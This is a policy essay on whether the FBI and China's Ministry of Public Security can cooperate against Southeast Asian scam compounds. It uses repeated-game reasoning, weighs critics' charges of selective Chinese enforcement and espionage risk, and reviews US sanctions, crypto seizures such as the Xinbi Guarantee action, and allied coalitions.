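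Cai Cuihong, a professor of international relations at Fudan, reaches a similar position from the Chinese side. In *Widening scope of digital and AI governance* (2026), Cai writes that cooperation "need not wait for broad strategic trust", because it can begin with a common interest in preventing major risks. Cai's earlier article, *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), lists AI-enabled fraud among the dangers the two governments can discuss, and argues that such cooperation needs boundaries. The newsletter aisafetychina calls this principle "bounded scope" in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

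The boundaries are meant to protect the rest of the relationship as well as secrets. Cai wants the governments to work on specific dangers without using them as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. She also insists on reciprocity. China could exchange methods for detecting deepfakes, but would refuse intrusive audits of its AI models. Fraud is only one item on her list, so she supports the narrow method more than she supports starting with fraud. She also thinks trade and industrial cooperation in AI need a basic framework of trust, and that only work against shared dangers can go ahead without one.

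The Diplomat's essay is more ambitious and proposes a division of labour. The United States has security partnerships with the Philippines, Vietnam, Indonesia and Thailand, and could train their police. China has more influence in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, where most of the compounds are. Presidents Biden and Xi had recently reached a tentative agreement on drugs, and the essay urged the two countries to extend it to scams, predicting that this would build trust. By 2026 the FBI and the MPS had working groups on both drugs and scams. It is doubtful that trust has grown, since Patel still speaks of China as an adversary.

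Morrison wants the United States and China to lead an international campaign against scams and fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that has killed many Americans, with Thailand, Singapore, Australia, Canada and Mexico among the other members. He argues that only governments acting at the highest level can shut down an industry with such powerful protectors. He may be right about the protectors, but a campaign that depends on two presidents is a poor first test, because any quarrel between them could stop it. Detectives working on a few cases might carry on despite a quarrel.

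### The arithmetic of repeated dealings

Enemies can cooperate if they expect to keep meeting. In the trenches of the First World War, soldiers often avoided shooting to kill as long as the men opposite did the same, even though their commanders had ordered otherwise. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) explains this with a game called the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the FBI and the MPS each decide every month whether to help with the other's cases. Helping takes time and gives away information, so each would most like to receive help without giving any. The payoffs in this table are invented, and are the numbers Axelrod uses to illustrate the game.

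| | MPS helps | MPS holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **FBI helps** | FBI 3, MPS 3 | FBI 0, MPS 5 |
| **FBI holds back** | FBI 5, MPS 0 | FBI 1, MPS 1 |

In a single month, each force does better by holding back, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other helps, and 1 instead of 0 if the other holds back. But if both hold back, they get 1 each when they could have had 3. Axelrod labels the payoffs T (temptation) for holding back while the other helps, R (reward) for mutual help, P (punishment) when both hold back, and S (sucker) for helping alone.

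The calculation changes when the game continues. Let *w* be the weight that a force gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is low if officials are impatient or expect the arrangement to collapse. Suppose also that one betrayal ends cooperation for good. Helping every month is worth R + *w*R + *w*²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − *w*). A force that betrays its partner gets T once and P every month after that, which adds up to T + *w*P/(1 − *w*). Helping is at least as good as betrayal when

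*w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If *w* is 0.9, helping is worth 30 points and betrayal 14. If *w* is only 0.3, helping is worth 4.3 points and betrayal 5.4. If the two forces discount the future only because the arrangement might end, a threshold of 0.5 means they must expect it to last at least two months on average, which is a modest requirement. Axelrod's reasoning doesn't require the two sides to like each other or even want the same things, so it works when one values returned fugitives and the other recovered savings.

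But the two sides may gain unequally. If one force's reward for mutual help falls to R = 1.5 and everything else stays the same, its threshold rises to (5 − 1.5)/(5 − 1), or 0.875, so it must expect the arrangement to last eight months instead of two. If *w* is 0.8, the other force still does better by helping, but the force with the smaller reward gets 7.5 points by helping and 9 by betraying, so cooperation fails.

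As China gets better at protecting its citizens, the scam compounds may target more foreigners, which would leave Chinese police with less to gain from helping the FBI. The introduction to *Whom Can We Trust?*, a later book from the research project behind Cook and colleagues' book, lists unequal payoffs among the conditions that make cooperation fragile.

The two sides could get around this by taking turns, with each helping alone one month and receiving help the next. Each would then get 0 and 5 in alternate months, an average of 2.5, which is better for the reluctant side than 1.5 every month. (Axelrod's strict definition of the game excludes such cases, because it requires R to be more than the average of T and S.) If a breach again ends all cooperation, the force whose turn it is to help must choose between alternating payoffs of 0 and 5, starting with 0, and a payoff of 1 every month.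 It will help if *w* is at least 0.25.

China might raid a compound that defrauds Americans, and the FBI might later help find a fugitive whom China wants. The FBI's four working groups and Morrison's pairing of scams with fentanyl both give the two governments more to trade. But either government might demand a favour that the other ought to refuse, such as the return of a political opponent.

### When police cannot see what their partner did

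Axelrod acknowledges that his basic model leaves out uncertainty about what the other player did. Police face this uncertainty all the time. If the FBI sends Chinese officers the address of a scam office and they report finding it empty, someone may have warned the gang, the gang may have moved a week earlier, or the officers may not have gone at all.

A force that secretly holds back can collect the temptation payoff until its partner notices. If that takes six months, the condition becomes *w*⁶ ≥ 0.5, which raises the threshold for *w* from 0.5 to about 0.89. False alarms can also end cooperation. If there is a 5% chance each month that one side will mistake an honest failure for a betrayal, and one such mistake ends cooperation, it has only a 54% chance of lasting a year.

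One remedy is to punish less severely. Axelrod suggests answering a betrayal with slightly less than full retaliation, so that a quarrel can die down. For example, the FBI might suspend the exchange of leads for a month instead of closing every working group. But milder punishment deters less. *Repeated Games*, a set of University of Georgia lecture notes, explains that cooperation requires less patience when the punishment is harsher. The notes also show that permanent refusal is stable, because if each side expects nothing from the other, neither gains by being the only one to help. Patience alone therefore won't get cooperation started.

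Axelrod advises meeting often and dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that cheating on any one step gains the cheater little. After the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the American diplomat Henry Kissinger arranged for Israel to withdraw from the Sinai in stages, matched by Egyptian steps towards normal relations. The FBI's dealings with China already partly follow this pattern. According to Patel, Chinese officers visit the United States one month and FBI staff go to China the next, and the two sides speak daily.

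Better checks also help. Governments struggled for years to agree on a ban on nuclear tests, partly because they could not reliably tell explosions from earthquakes. By the early 1980s, scientists had largely solved that problem. Checks on police cooperation would be less technical. Each lead could have a number and a deadline for a reply, and an officer from the country that sent it could attend any resulting raid.

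### A ladder of cooperation

Cooperation between police forces can take very different forms. This ladder runs roughly from the least demanding to the most.

| Form of cooperation | What the two sides do | What each side risks | What each side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel enforcement | Act against the same criminals separately, without a shared plan | Almost nothing | Public announcements |
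| Sharing leads | Exchange phone numbers, wallet addresses and locations | Revealing whom it is watching, and perhaps how | Whether the partner replied and acted |
| Handing over evidence | Supply bank records, messages and statements for use in court | Misuse of personal data and exposure of witnesses | How the evidence was used at trial, but not whether anyone copied it |
| Joint operations | Plan and carry out the same raid or arrests | Leaks of the plan, and exposure of officers and methods | Most of what happens on the day |
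| Returning suspects | Send wanted people to the other country | An unfair trial or mistreatment, which it cannot undo | The charges and the trial, if the court is open |
| Common rules | Agree on definitions, procedures and deadlines | Some freedom to act alone | Whether the partner keeps to the rules over several years |

Parallel enforcement is not yet cooperation in Keohane's sense, because neither government adjusts its plans to suit the other. It can also leave each side worse off if raids push gangs to target the other's citizens. Even a simple warning to the other government, such as the date of the next raid, would begin to change that.

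Governments don't have to take up forms of cooperation in order of ambition, and the more ambitious forms are not always harder to check. Joint operations require more than exchanges of evidence, but officers in the same building can see whether their partners do the job. Working in a third country makes this easier, because neither side has to let foreign police make arrests on its own soil. Common rules may require very little of governments at first. In September 2026 Beijing launched an international alliance against telecom and online fraud, with 46 founding members and 34 observers. It would help victims more if it required members to answer requests to freeze stolen money within hours.

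Exchanging leads is probably the best first test, because a failure would show up in the records and do little damage. The FBI could send the MPS two sets of leads of similar quality, one about gangs that mainly defraud Chinese people and one about gangs that mainly defraud Americans. After three months, it could compare how many leads in each set Chinese police had acted on. If they had acted only on the first set, that would be evidence of selective enforcement. The MPS could run the same test on the FBI, with leads about people in the United States who launder money for the gangs. Neither side would have to believe the other's promises, but both should send only information that would do little harm if it leaked.

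## The case that Beijing is an unsafe partner

Some American critics expect the MPS to ignore leads about gangs that rob Americans. They accuse Beijing of selective enforcement, meaning that it acts against crimes that hurt its own citizens or interests but leaves similar crimes against others alone. They also say that some Chinese crime bosses have friends in the state, that Chinese police use scams to justify working in other countries, and that visits to FBI buildings help Chinese spies.

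Most of these arguments appear in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025), and the Commission returned to them in March 2026. In May 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a bipartisan investigation, *Crime, Corruption, and Power*. The warning about spies comes from Jeff Crocker, a former FBI supervisory agent.

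### Whose victims count

In December 2025 China's Ministry of Public Security published a list of 100 senior figures wanted for scams "targeting Chinese citizens", and offered 200,000 yuan ($28,400) for information leading to an arrest. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission mentions the list in arguing that Beijing ignores crimes against foreigners. Jason Tower, then the Myanmar country director of the U.S. Institute of Peace, testified in March 2025 that Chinese crackdowns had made it far more costly to scam people in China, so the gangs were targeting people elsewhere. He also said, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that Beijing had little interest in groups that laundered money back into China or had close ties to its political elite. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said Beijing could act against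 these criminals "but it chooses not to", according to *Khanna, Moolenaar Release Investigation*, published by the committee's Democrats.

Police normally put their own citizens first. The Scam Center Strike Force pursues compounds because they rob Americans, and Patel defends his dealings with China as a way to gain something for the United States. A list of people wanted for robbing Chinese victims therefore proves little. The accusation becomes serious if Chinese police could easily stop a gang that robs foreigners but choose not to.

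The House committee thinks China had the power to act against scam bosses in Cambodia, because it has often persuaded other governments to hand over its citizens. Its main example is Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. American prosecutors charged him in October 2025 over forced-labour scam compounds, and Cambodia sent him to China the following January, after years of press reports about his company. The committee infers that Beijing acted only once doing nothing had become too damaging. But it also cites interviews in which Chinese officials said they had sought Chen's extradition years earlier, and it thinks Beijing held back to protect its relations with Cambodia's rulers. If so, China may not have wanted Americans robbed, but it cared more about those relations, and it could hold back again if the FBI sent it a lead about another well-connected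 man in Cambodia.

Beijing points to its arrests. The Ministry of Public Security says it brought home more than 8,000 Chinese nationals from Southeast Asian scam centres in 2025, and Chinese prosecutors charged about 78,000 people with online fraud in 2024, 54% more than the year before. China is clearly not ignoring the industry, but these totals don't show how many of the accused had defrauded foreigners, so they aren't enough to determine whether enforcement is selective.

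### "Chinese don't scam Chinese"

In March 2021 China's Ministry of Public Security (MPS) released a video of dozens of young men whom police had arrested for online fraud in Myanmar. They chanted that they had returned to the motherland and that "Chinese don't scam Chinese", slang for roughly "you can trust me". The video went viral. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, some gangs took the phrase as a motto and started looking for foreign victims.

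In June 2021 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued an opinion on online fraud together with the national prosecution service and the MPS. The opinion, which guides lower courts, prosecutors and police in applying the law, said that committing online fraud from abroad against "residents inside the country" violated the Criminal Law. The Commission thinks this wording appeared to leave out foreign victims, and that the gangs took it as permission to continue as long as they robbed foreigners. In July 2024 the same three bodies clarified in another opinion that fraud against people outside China was also a crime.

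The 2021 opinion probably never made such fraud legal. By the spring of 2022, while that opinion was the current guidance, police in Jiangxi had arrested the four men who targeted Japanese victims. In April 2024, three months before the new opinion, the state newspaper Legal Daily discussed how to calculate the sums stolen in scams on foreigners, which would have been pointless if the scams were lawful. In 2021, the drafters may simply have been writing about the victims who were complaining to them.

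Still, criminals act on what they believe the law to be. A Chinese lawyer who has worked with many people accused of these scams said many of them thought robbing foreigners was legal, or even patriotic. When the Jiangxi case became public, some people on Chinese social media called the men "anti-Japanese heroes". The authorities left the ambiguity in place for three years. It is an inference that they did so to steer gangs towards foreigners, and the Commission offers no document that shows it.

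### Fraud against foreigners from inside China

China's own territory is the fairest place to judge Beijing's willingness to stop fraud, because no Cambodian senator or Burmese militia can obstruct the police there. Former compound workers run small operations from flats and offices in Chinese cities, and these often target only foreigners. Chinese speakers call this *shā yáng pán*, or "foreigner butchering", a play on the Chinese name for pig butchering. The scammers avoid Chinese victims because they would go to the local police.

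Fraud operations have plenty of recruits. Chinese courts have punished some kingpins harshly, but ordinary workers usually serve a few months to a few years, and the Commission estimates that tens of thousands of them are being released.

The Commission counts at least 40 legal cases over foreigner butchering inside China "in recent years". If each case had 20 defendants (an invented figure), they would total 800 people over several years, or about 1% of the number charged with online fraud in 2024 alone. The true number of cases may be higher, since 40 is a minimum, but even if it were several times higher, Chinese prosecutors would still be spending very little of their effort on people who defraud foreigners from inside China.

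Much of this has an innocent explanation. A man in Ohio who loses his savings to a romance scam may complain to the FBI, but he probably has no idea that the scammers were a team in Jiangxi. Foreign victims almost never report to the Chinese authorities, so prosecutors have little hard evidence of who lost money and how much. The authorities rarely catch the bosses, and the low-level scammers often receive little or no punishment. State media have run campaigns to remind people that scamming foreigners is also a crime, which suggests that the government does not want the scams to continue.

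But Chinese police do not depend entirely on complaints. When they raid a flat, they can seize phones that may still hold the chats with victims. The FBI could supply the missing victim statements and payment records. Suppose it sent China's Ministry of Public Security a batch of complaints that it had traced to addresses in China. Prosecutions would suggest that the police had lacked evidence, while a failure to act would give the critics a much stronger case than they have now.

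### Crime bosses with friends in the state

In 2017 She Zhijiang, a convicted criminal with a long history in illegal gambling, launched a $15 billion "smart city" in Shwe Kokko, on Myanmar's border with Thailand. He promoted it as part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment in foreign infrastructure. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that senior Chinese embassy officials took part in the signing ceremony, the state news agency Xinhua praised the project, and several state-owned companies won contracts to build it. By 2021 Shwe Kokko had become the region's largest hub for Chinese scam gangs. Beijing then denied that the project had ever been part of the Initiative, and in 2022 it issued an international warrant for She.

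Chinese officials therefore gave a criminal credibility, despite reports that he had designed the city for illicit business. They may not have known it would fill with scam compounds, and the warrant shows that their support had limits.

The case of Wan Kuok-koi, known as Broken Tooth, is harder to excuse. He led the Macau branch of the 14K, one of Asia's most notorious Chinese crime syndicates, and spent 14 years in prison. In 2017 he founded an association in Cambodia that spreads Beijing's views on Hong Kong and Taiwan. Two years later he made a deal with an armed group in Myanmar to build the Dongmei Zone, which became a cluster of scam compounds. He has said he now fights "for the CCP". The United States sanctioned him in 2020. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, Reva Price, a member of the Commission, said that a body affiliated with the party had given Wan an award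 for propaganda by one of his organisations, and that China had done nothing about his scam centres. His politics and the award are facts, as far as anyone outside China can tell. After years of inaction, it is reasonable to guess that Beijing spares him because of them, but no one has published an order to protect him.

The House committee's new evidence concerns a state-owned builder, China Construction Fourth Engineering Division, which built Prince Group buildings in Cambodia. The builder announced in March 2018 that it had won a contract for one of them, in the coastal city of Sihanoukville. The committee says gangs used forced labour in some of these buildings to defraud Americans. Medill's *Representatives release bipartisan investigative report on Chinese linked scam networks* (2026) quotes Moolenaar accusing Beijing of a "deliberate failure" to hold the network to account. Ro Khanna,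 the committee's senior Democrat, said at the same event that the scams were "not a vast conspiracy by the Chinese government".

Khanna's reading fits the evidence better. A building contract shows that a state company did business with Prince Group, but not that the company knew how tenants would use the rooms. The committee does not call American companies the main wrongdoers when gangs advertise on Meta's platforms or connect through Starlink satellites. The builder deserves the same caution, although the Chinese state has far more control over it. American prosecutors make a more serious allegation, that Prince Group bribed Chinese police and security officials for protection.

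To separate evidence from suspicion, the committee sorts China's conduct into three postures and judges each one for Cambodia.

| Posture | What it means | Evidence the committee looks for | Its judgement on Cambodia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive tolerance | Authorities know of the crime and could act, but do not do so consistently | Years of inaction despite credible reports; arrests of minor figures only | The best-supported finding |
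| Instrumental enablement | People or bodies linked to the state do something that makes the crime easier or more profitable | Help from state companies; diplomatic protection; raids that spare favoured groups | Supported |
| Strategic exploitation | The state uses the crime for its wider aims, without necessarily directing it | Lasting protection of major gangs whose activities suit those aims | Possible, but not established |

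The finding of enablement in the middle row is weaker than it looks. In its chapter on Cambodia, the committee defines enablement as selective actions that "shaped, stabilized, or constrained" the criminals, so even selective arrests could count. The finding of tolerance is stronger, because Cambodia's scam industry grew for years after Chinese authorities had publicly acknowledged the problem.

Andrew Bailey, the FBI's co-deputy director, said in Bangkok in June 2026 that the bureau had found clear links between Chinese criminal groups and the compounds, but no evidence that members of the Chinese government ran or directed them. The FBI was treating the gangs as financially motivated, according to China National News' *"Chinese criminal enterprises" linked to "scam compounds throughout Southeast Asia and beyond"*. Bailey's answer does not rule out tolerance or bribery, which need no direction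 from above. The FBI also has a stake in the question because it is building a partnership with the MPS, but the House committee has no such stake and reached the same conclusion.

China's own trials are unlikely to reveal who protected the scam bosses. The Bai family had ruled a town on the Myanmar border, and the crimes a Chinese court announced against them included more than 31,000 counts of online fraud. State media released a documentary about the case at the time of the announcement, but it left out the part Chinese officials had played in the family's rise, according to the Global Initiative's *China’s acquiescence to Myanmar’s military regime fuels foreigner butchering scam epidemic*. American investigators who relied on Chinese evidence could expect similar gaps.

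### Police aid and influence abroad

The Commission also argues that China uses the scam problem to place its police in other countries. Laos agreed to closer law enforcement cooperation in 2023 and Cambodia in 2024. Thailand, a U.S. treaty ally, had long refused to let Chinese police operate in the country. After the young actor's disappearance in January 2025, Chinese tourist arrivals reportedly fell by 33%. The Thai prime minister met Xi Jinping in February and promised closer cooperation, and later that month Thailand let Chinese officials and security forces take part in raids across the border in Myanmar. Charter flights took thousands of Chinese citizens home. Thai academics and opposition politicians said the arrangement violated Thai sovereignty.

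Chinese diplomats have proposed similar help to Angola, Zambia and Nigeria. According to the Commission's March 2026 report, this aid often includes equipment, training and surveillance technology, which strengthen authoritarian control, make the host country dependent on Chinese security services and leave it less willing to work with the United States.

The agreements and the Thai raids are on the public record, but their effect on relations with Washington is less certain. Bailey's appearance in Bangkok 16 months after the raids suggests that Thailand had not given up working with the FBI. China also has obvious reasons to send police where Chinese gangs hold Chinese captives. The Commission urges Washington to treat scam centres as a "strategic opportunity" to strengthen police ties with Thailand and the Philippines, so it objects to China's influence more than to this way of building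 it.

Critics also accuse Beijing of both expanding its influence and neglecting foreign victims, and the two charges are hard to reconcile. In December 2024 Nigerian officials arrested 148 Chinese nationals in a seven-storey building in Lagos, where they had allegedly trained hundreds of Nigerians to defraud people in North America and Europe. Three months later the Chinese ambassador offered a working group to help Nigeria collect evidence and trace the fraud. The Commission lists this as an attempt to gain influence. If Beijing had offered nothing, critics would have cited the case as proof that it ignores foreign victims. Beijing may want both to gain influence and to help victims, and a better question for the FBI is whether China's help leads to punishment for the people who defrauded them.

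The devices Chinese police seize in raids are a more concrete worry. Chinese documents show that officers who joined raids in Laos in 2023 confiscated at least 640 computers and phones, and in August 2024 the MPS announced that its forces had brought back a "large quantity" of devices from Myanmar. These probably hold personal details of American victims, along with leads on the gangs. Tower testified that China had been unwilling to share what it found on them. Victims who sent intimate messages and lists of their assets to scammers posing as lovers are easier to blackmail, although no one has shown that Chinese intelligence has used the data this way.

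### Chinese officers at the FBI

The MPS officers who come to the United States under Patel's exchanges have visited several FBI facilities. Crocker told Winter that China and Russia are "our enemies, period", and that their agents would use any access to American sites to infiltrate them. He said police cooperation is "great cover for them", and he thinks the visits expose government buildings, contractors, diplomats and the intelligence agencies.

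Patel replied that the FBI knows who is coming and vets them, and that it takes counterintelligence measures whenever foreigners visit. Three former FBI employees said these measures usually include electronic and physical surveillance, especially of visitors from the most dangerous rivals. Vetting can expose an intelligence officer posing as a detective, but it does much less against a real detective who reports to an intelligence service when he gets home. Surveillance doesn't stop him from remembering names, faces and how agents work.

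The measures also need staff. Lucas (2026) reported in October, in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*, that these squads have suffered deep cuts because Trump and Patel have moved the bureau's attention to violent crime and immigration. Patel's assurance therefore depends on squads that his own priorities have weakened.

Chinese espionage against Americans is a current concern for the FBI. In June 2026 it disabled 13 websites that Chinese intelligence had allegedly used to blackmail Americans with security clearances, according to Magnier's *FBI disables 13 Chinese suspected spying websites targeting US officials* (2026). Some cases connect spying with scams. Philippine police have raided scam centres near two air bases, one of them open to American forces, and reportedly seized sophisticated listening equipment. Alice Guo, a former Philippine mayor who had licensed a huge scam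 compound in her town, has faced allegations that Chinese state security arranged her election campaign. Prosecutors charged a California estate agent with working as a Chinese agent, and court filings link her and her partner to people in large criminal enterprises, according to CBS News' *Alleged Chinese agent has ties to overseas scam group, federal records show* (2026).

These are mostly allegations, and a link between a suspected agent and a gang doesn't show that the gang worked for the state. None of them involves an MPS officer on an FBI visit. Crocker retired in 2024, before the current exchanges began, so he was judging the danger from his general knowledge of Chinese and Russian services. The lack of a known case doesn't refute his argument, because a successful infiltration might go unnoticed for years.

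The FBI could reduce much of this risk without ending the exchanges if the two sides met in hotels, embassies or third countries and sent the same few officers each time. FBI agents also learn something on their return visits to China, where their hosts presumably watch them just as closely. Crocker's objection is stronger against bringing Chinese officers into FBI offices than against sending the MPS a list of wallet addresses.

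### Conditions the critics would set

Most of these critics do not want to end cooperation. The House committee advises against complete disengagement from Beijing and welcomes cooperation that verifiably benefits American citizens, trafficking victims or partner governments. Citing the Dubai raids, it warns against too much optimism when Beijing helps shortly before a major summit. Khanna calls verifiable cooperation essential to getting justice and compensation for victims. The Commission wants scams to be a priority in negotiations with Beijing. Moolenaar's main project is a bill to create a federal task force against the gangs. The House passed it in November 2026, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026), but his committee's report still recommends tactical cooperation with China.

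The committee does not say what would count as verifiable. For example, the FBI could ask for the names, payment records and wallet addresses of American victims on the phones that Chinese police took from Laos and Myanmar. Handing these over would reveal little about China's own methods, and China has no legitimate use for the victims' data except as evidence. The FBI could check the names against complaints it already holds, so the MPS could not satisfy the request with invented ones.

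## The case for pressure and separate coalitions

If the MPS refused to hand over that data, Washington could penalize China for refusing or form a coalition of allies to fight the gangs without Chinese help. Supporters of both approaches doubt that Beijing will help Americans unprompted, but those who favor pressure still aim to secure its cooperation.

### From fentanyl to scams

Days before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Wilson Center's *An Opportunity to Safeguard America from Chinese Cybercriminals* urged him to press China on scams as he had on fentanyl. In 2025 Trump used tariffs to push China to act against the drug trade, and Beijing agreed to cooperate. The essay concludes that Beijing can act against criminals tied to China "when sufficiently pressed", and recommends sustained diplomatic and economic pressure alongside the Strike Force's investigations.

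An agreement to cooperate does not by itself mean fewer drugs, and Beijing would find it harder to deliver on scams than on fentanyl. Chinese inspectors can freely visit the chemical companies in China that supply much of the raw material for fentanyl, but most scam compounds are in countries where Chinese police need the host government's permission to act. Tariffs might therefore work best as pressure for steps within Beijing's control, such as prosecuting people who defraud foreigners from Chinese cities.

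In Axelrod's game, with the payoffs used earlier, holding back earns the MPS 2 points more than helping if the FBI helps, and 1 point more if the FBI also holds back. If Washington imposes a penalty of more than 2 points every time the MPS holds back, helping becomes the better choice in any single month, and the two sides no longer need trust or a long future together.

But Washington has to know when the MPS held back. Suppose it imposes the penalty in half the months when the MPS held back and, by mistake, in a quarter of those when the MPS helped. Holding back then raises the chance of punishment by only 25 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 8 points to have the same effect. If Washington cannot tell the two cases apart, no penalty is large enough. Pressure therefore needs the same checks as cooperation, such as numbered leads with deadlines. Washington must also be willing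 to lift a tariff when the MPS helps, or the MPS has no reason to help.

Other analysts expect Beijing to want something in return for cooperating. Toh, in *US, China Spur Southeast Asian Scam Crackdown*, quotes Andre Wheeler, who runs the Australian consultancy Asia Pacific Connex, as saying that any cooperation between the two countries on scams would be transactional. Wheeler thinks Beijing would judge a crackdown by whether it kept open the trade corridor through Myanmar to the port of Kyaukphyu, which could mean helping the junta control unrest along the route. He thinks Trump would want progress against drugs.

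Wheeler is predicting motives and points to no actual deal. Patel's "wins for America" are just as transactional. The more serious problem is that Americans could get some scammers arrested while people in Myanmar are left with a better-equipped junta.

### Tools that need no Chinese consent

The United States can do a good deal by itself, mainly because the gangs depend on dollars and on companies subject to American courts.

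Sanctions are the simplest tool. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control adds a person or company to a public list. American banks and businesses must then freeze any of the target's property they hold and stop dealing with the target. Many foreign banks follow suit because they need access to dollars. Police elsewhere can also use the list as a lead. According to Toh, the American and British sanctions announcements on Prince Group helped Singapore's police seize assets they suspected of belonging to the network. Sanctions have less effect on a landlord whose wealth is in land and casinos in a friendly country.

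An indictment, a formal criminal charge by a grand jury, makes travel risky for the accused because another country might arrest and extradite him, but it cannot force a government to hand him over. Chen Zhi's case shows how this can hurt American victims. Three months after American prosecutors charged him, Cambodia sent him to China, where the prosecutors cannot easily question him. If the charges pushed Beijing to act, the pressure worked, but it also put the main suspect out of the prosecutors' reach.

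Prosecutors can seize money even when they cannot reach its owner. Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, so investigators can follow stolen coins from wallet to wallet. Launderers often use stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that aim to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Tether, the company that issues the most popular stablecoin, USDT, can freeze USDT in any wallet. Once the coins are frozen, prosecutors can ask a court for permission to seize them.

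By September 2026 the Scam Center Strike Force had restrained about $938 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026). At the Treasury's figure of $10 billion a year, Americans would have lost about nine times that amount in the ten months since the force's launch. Some of the restrained money was probably stolen earlier or from people outside the United States. The money is only frozen, and victims get none of it until the courts decide who owns it. The government's much larger claim on Prince Group's bitcoin is a separate case.

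The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security added a Threat Disruption Center in November 2026 to sort victims' complaints and pass information to companies that can block payments. *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime* (Greig, 2026) reports that the center had already moved to take down more than 1,600 scam websites and given a screening network more than 6,600 suspicious wallet addresses. The wallet addresses may be more useful, because a gang can replace a website cheaply, as the $200 copy of a trading site showed.

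### The action against Xinbi Guarantee

On 9 September 2026, the Strike Force took its biggest action against the scam industry's suppliers. It targeted Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-language marketplace on Telegram whose vendors sold money laundering, stolen personal data and deepfake software. Xinbi held each payment in escrow. A scam company that wanted its money laundered sent the fee to Xinbi, which released it only when the launderer had done the job. Criminals who had never met could do business because they only had to trust Xinbi.

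The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic says Xinbi had processed at least $24 billion since 2022. According to Reddick (2026), in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*, that made it the second-largest illicit online marketplace in history. Huione Guarantee, the largest, handled $31 billion before it closed. Xinbi had more than 4,600 vendors the week before the US action.

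American agencies took several actions against the Xinbi marketplace at once. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* announced sanctions on it, which Britain had also imposed in March. The Treasury also sanctioned the Cambodian developer of Xinbi's payment app and the maker of an encrypted messaging app that its launderers allegedly used. A court authorised the seizure of Xinbi's Telegram channels. With help from Tether and Elliptic, investigators took $52.8 million from 52 wallets, including two, holding $12 million, in which Xinbi collected vendors' payments.

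The action against Xinbi was stronger than the amount seized suggests, which was about 0.2% of everything that had passed through the service. An escrow service depends on its customers' belief that their deposits are safe, and Xinbi had to tell them that unlocking large sums of USDT was harder than it had expected. It also announced a move to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Tom Robinson, a founder of Elliptic, expects Xinbi to try to relaunch but thinks the sanctions will make that very difficult.

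Xinbi's administrators could still post messages to customers. Xinbi had grown by taking in criminals after Telegram closed Huione Guarantee, and Telegram did not close Xinbi when researchers asked it to. American action can make the gangs' services slower, more expensive and less reliable, but someone else has to arrest the people who run them.

### Partners with victims and partners with compounds

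Britain is the easiest partner for Washington, since it has many victims and already shares intelligence with the United States. On 3 September 2026 the Justice Department signed a memorandum with Britain's National Crime Agency and British prosecutors. The two sides will investigate the same targets in parallel, share information on the syndicates and discuss which country should bring each case, according to *US, Britain to coordinate on scam center takedowns* (Greig, 2026). They had already found significant overlap between their cases, and planned an event in London in October with private companies to disrupt the syndicates.

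This goes well beyond parallel enforcement. The choice of country for a trial matters because one court may reject evidence that another accepts, and because two prosecutions can interfere with each other. MercoPress' *UK-led Five Eyes action to disrupt global fraud networks* (2026) reports that the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have also backed a package of British-led measures against fraud.

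None of these countries is home to the big compounds, so Washington also needs partners in Southeast Asia. In July 2026 the United States and Thailand held a two-day summit on scam centres, attended by representatives of nearly 20 countries and hundreds of police and other officials, AP reported. Patel discussed intelligence exchanges with the Thai prime minister, then flew to Cambodia to meet Prime Minister Hun Manet. The American embassy there wanted more action against senior bosses, and better information about compound owners and the officials who help them. Some of the people in Cambodia who could supply that information may themselves be owners or officials who help them.

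The Strike Force also sent a team to Madagascar, where it helped local police take down 13 Chinese-run compounds and arrest dozens of alleged leaders. Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in charge of the force, said the leaders were "interestingly quickly repatriated to China". The raids may have protected Americans, but Chinese police now hold the suspects who know where the money went.

Congress may write this work into law. The Dismantle Foreign Scam Syndicates Act, which Moolenaar led with his fellow Republican Jefferson Shreve, would create a federal task force to shut down China-linked syndicates that rob Americans. The Select Committee on the CCP has urged the Senate to pass the bill quickly. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse. The Strike Force already does similar work, but a later administration could close it with a memo,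 whereas abolishing a task force created by law would require Congress to act.

### China's own network

China has spent longer than the United States building partnerships in the places where the compounds are. It leads the Lancang-Mekong Integrated Law Enforcement and Security Cooperation Center, whose other members are Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Thailand and Vietnam. Since 2023 the members have used the center to share intelligence, plan raids and send suspects home, according to Stephen Olson's Fulcrum article *Cyberfraud in Southeast Asia*. The center began a new phase of this work in 2025.

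China then set out to build a global alliance against telecom and online fraud. In July 2026 Jiang Guoli, who heads the MPS's criminal investigation bureau, explained why such fraud was hard to stamp out, according to 香港中通社's *國際打擊電信網絡詐騙聯盟在江蘇連雲港成立* (2026). He said that the fraud dens sit in remote areas abroad and that whole supply chains serve them, from software to money laundering. Countries' laws also differ, he said, and their procedures for sharing information, making joint arrests and returning suspects do not fit together. American prosecutors would probably agree with most of these points.

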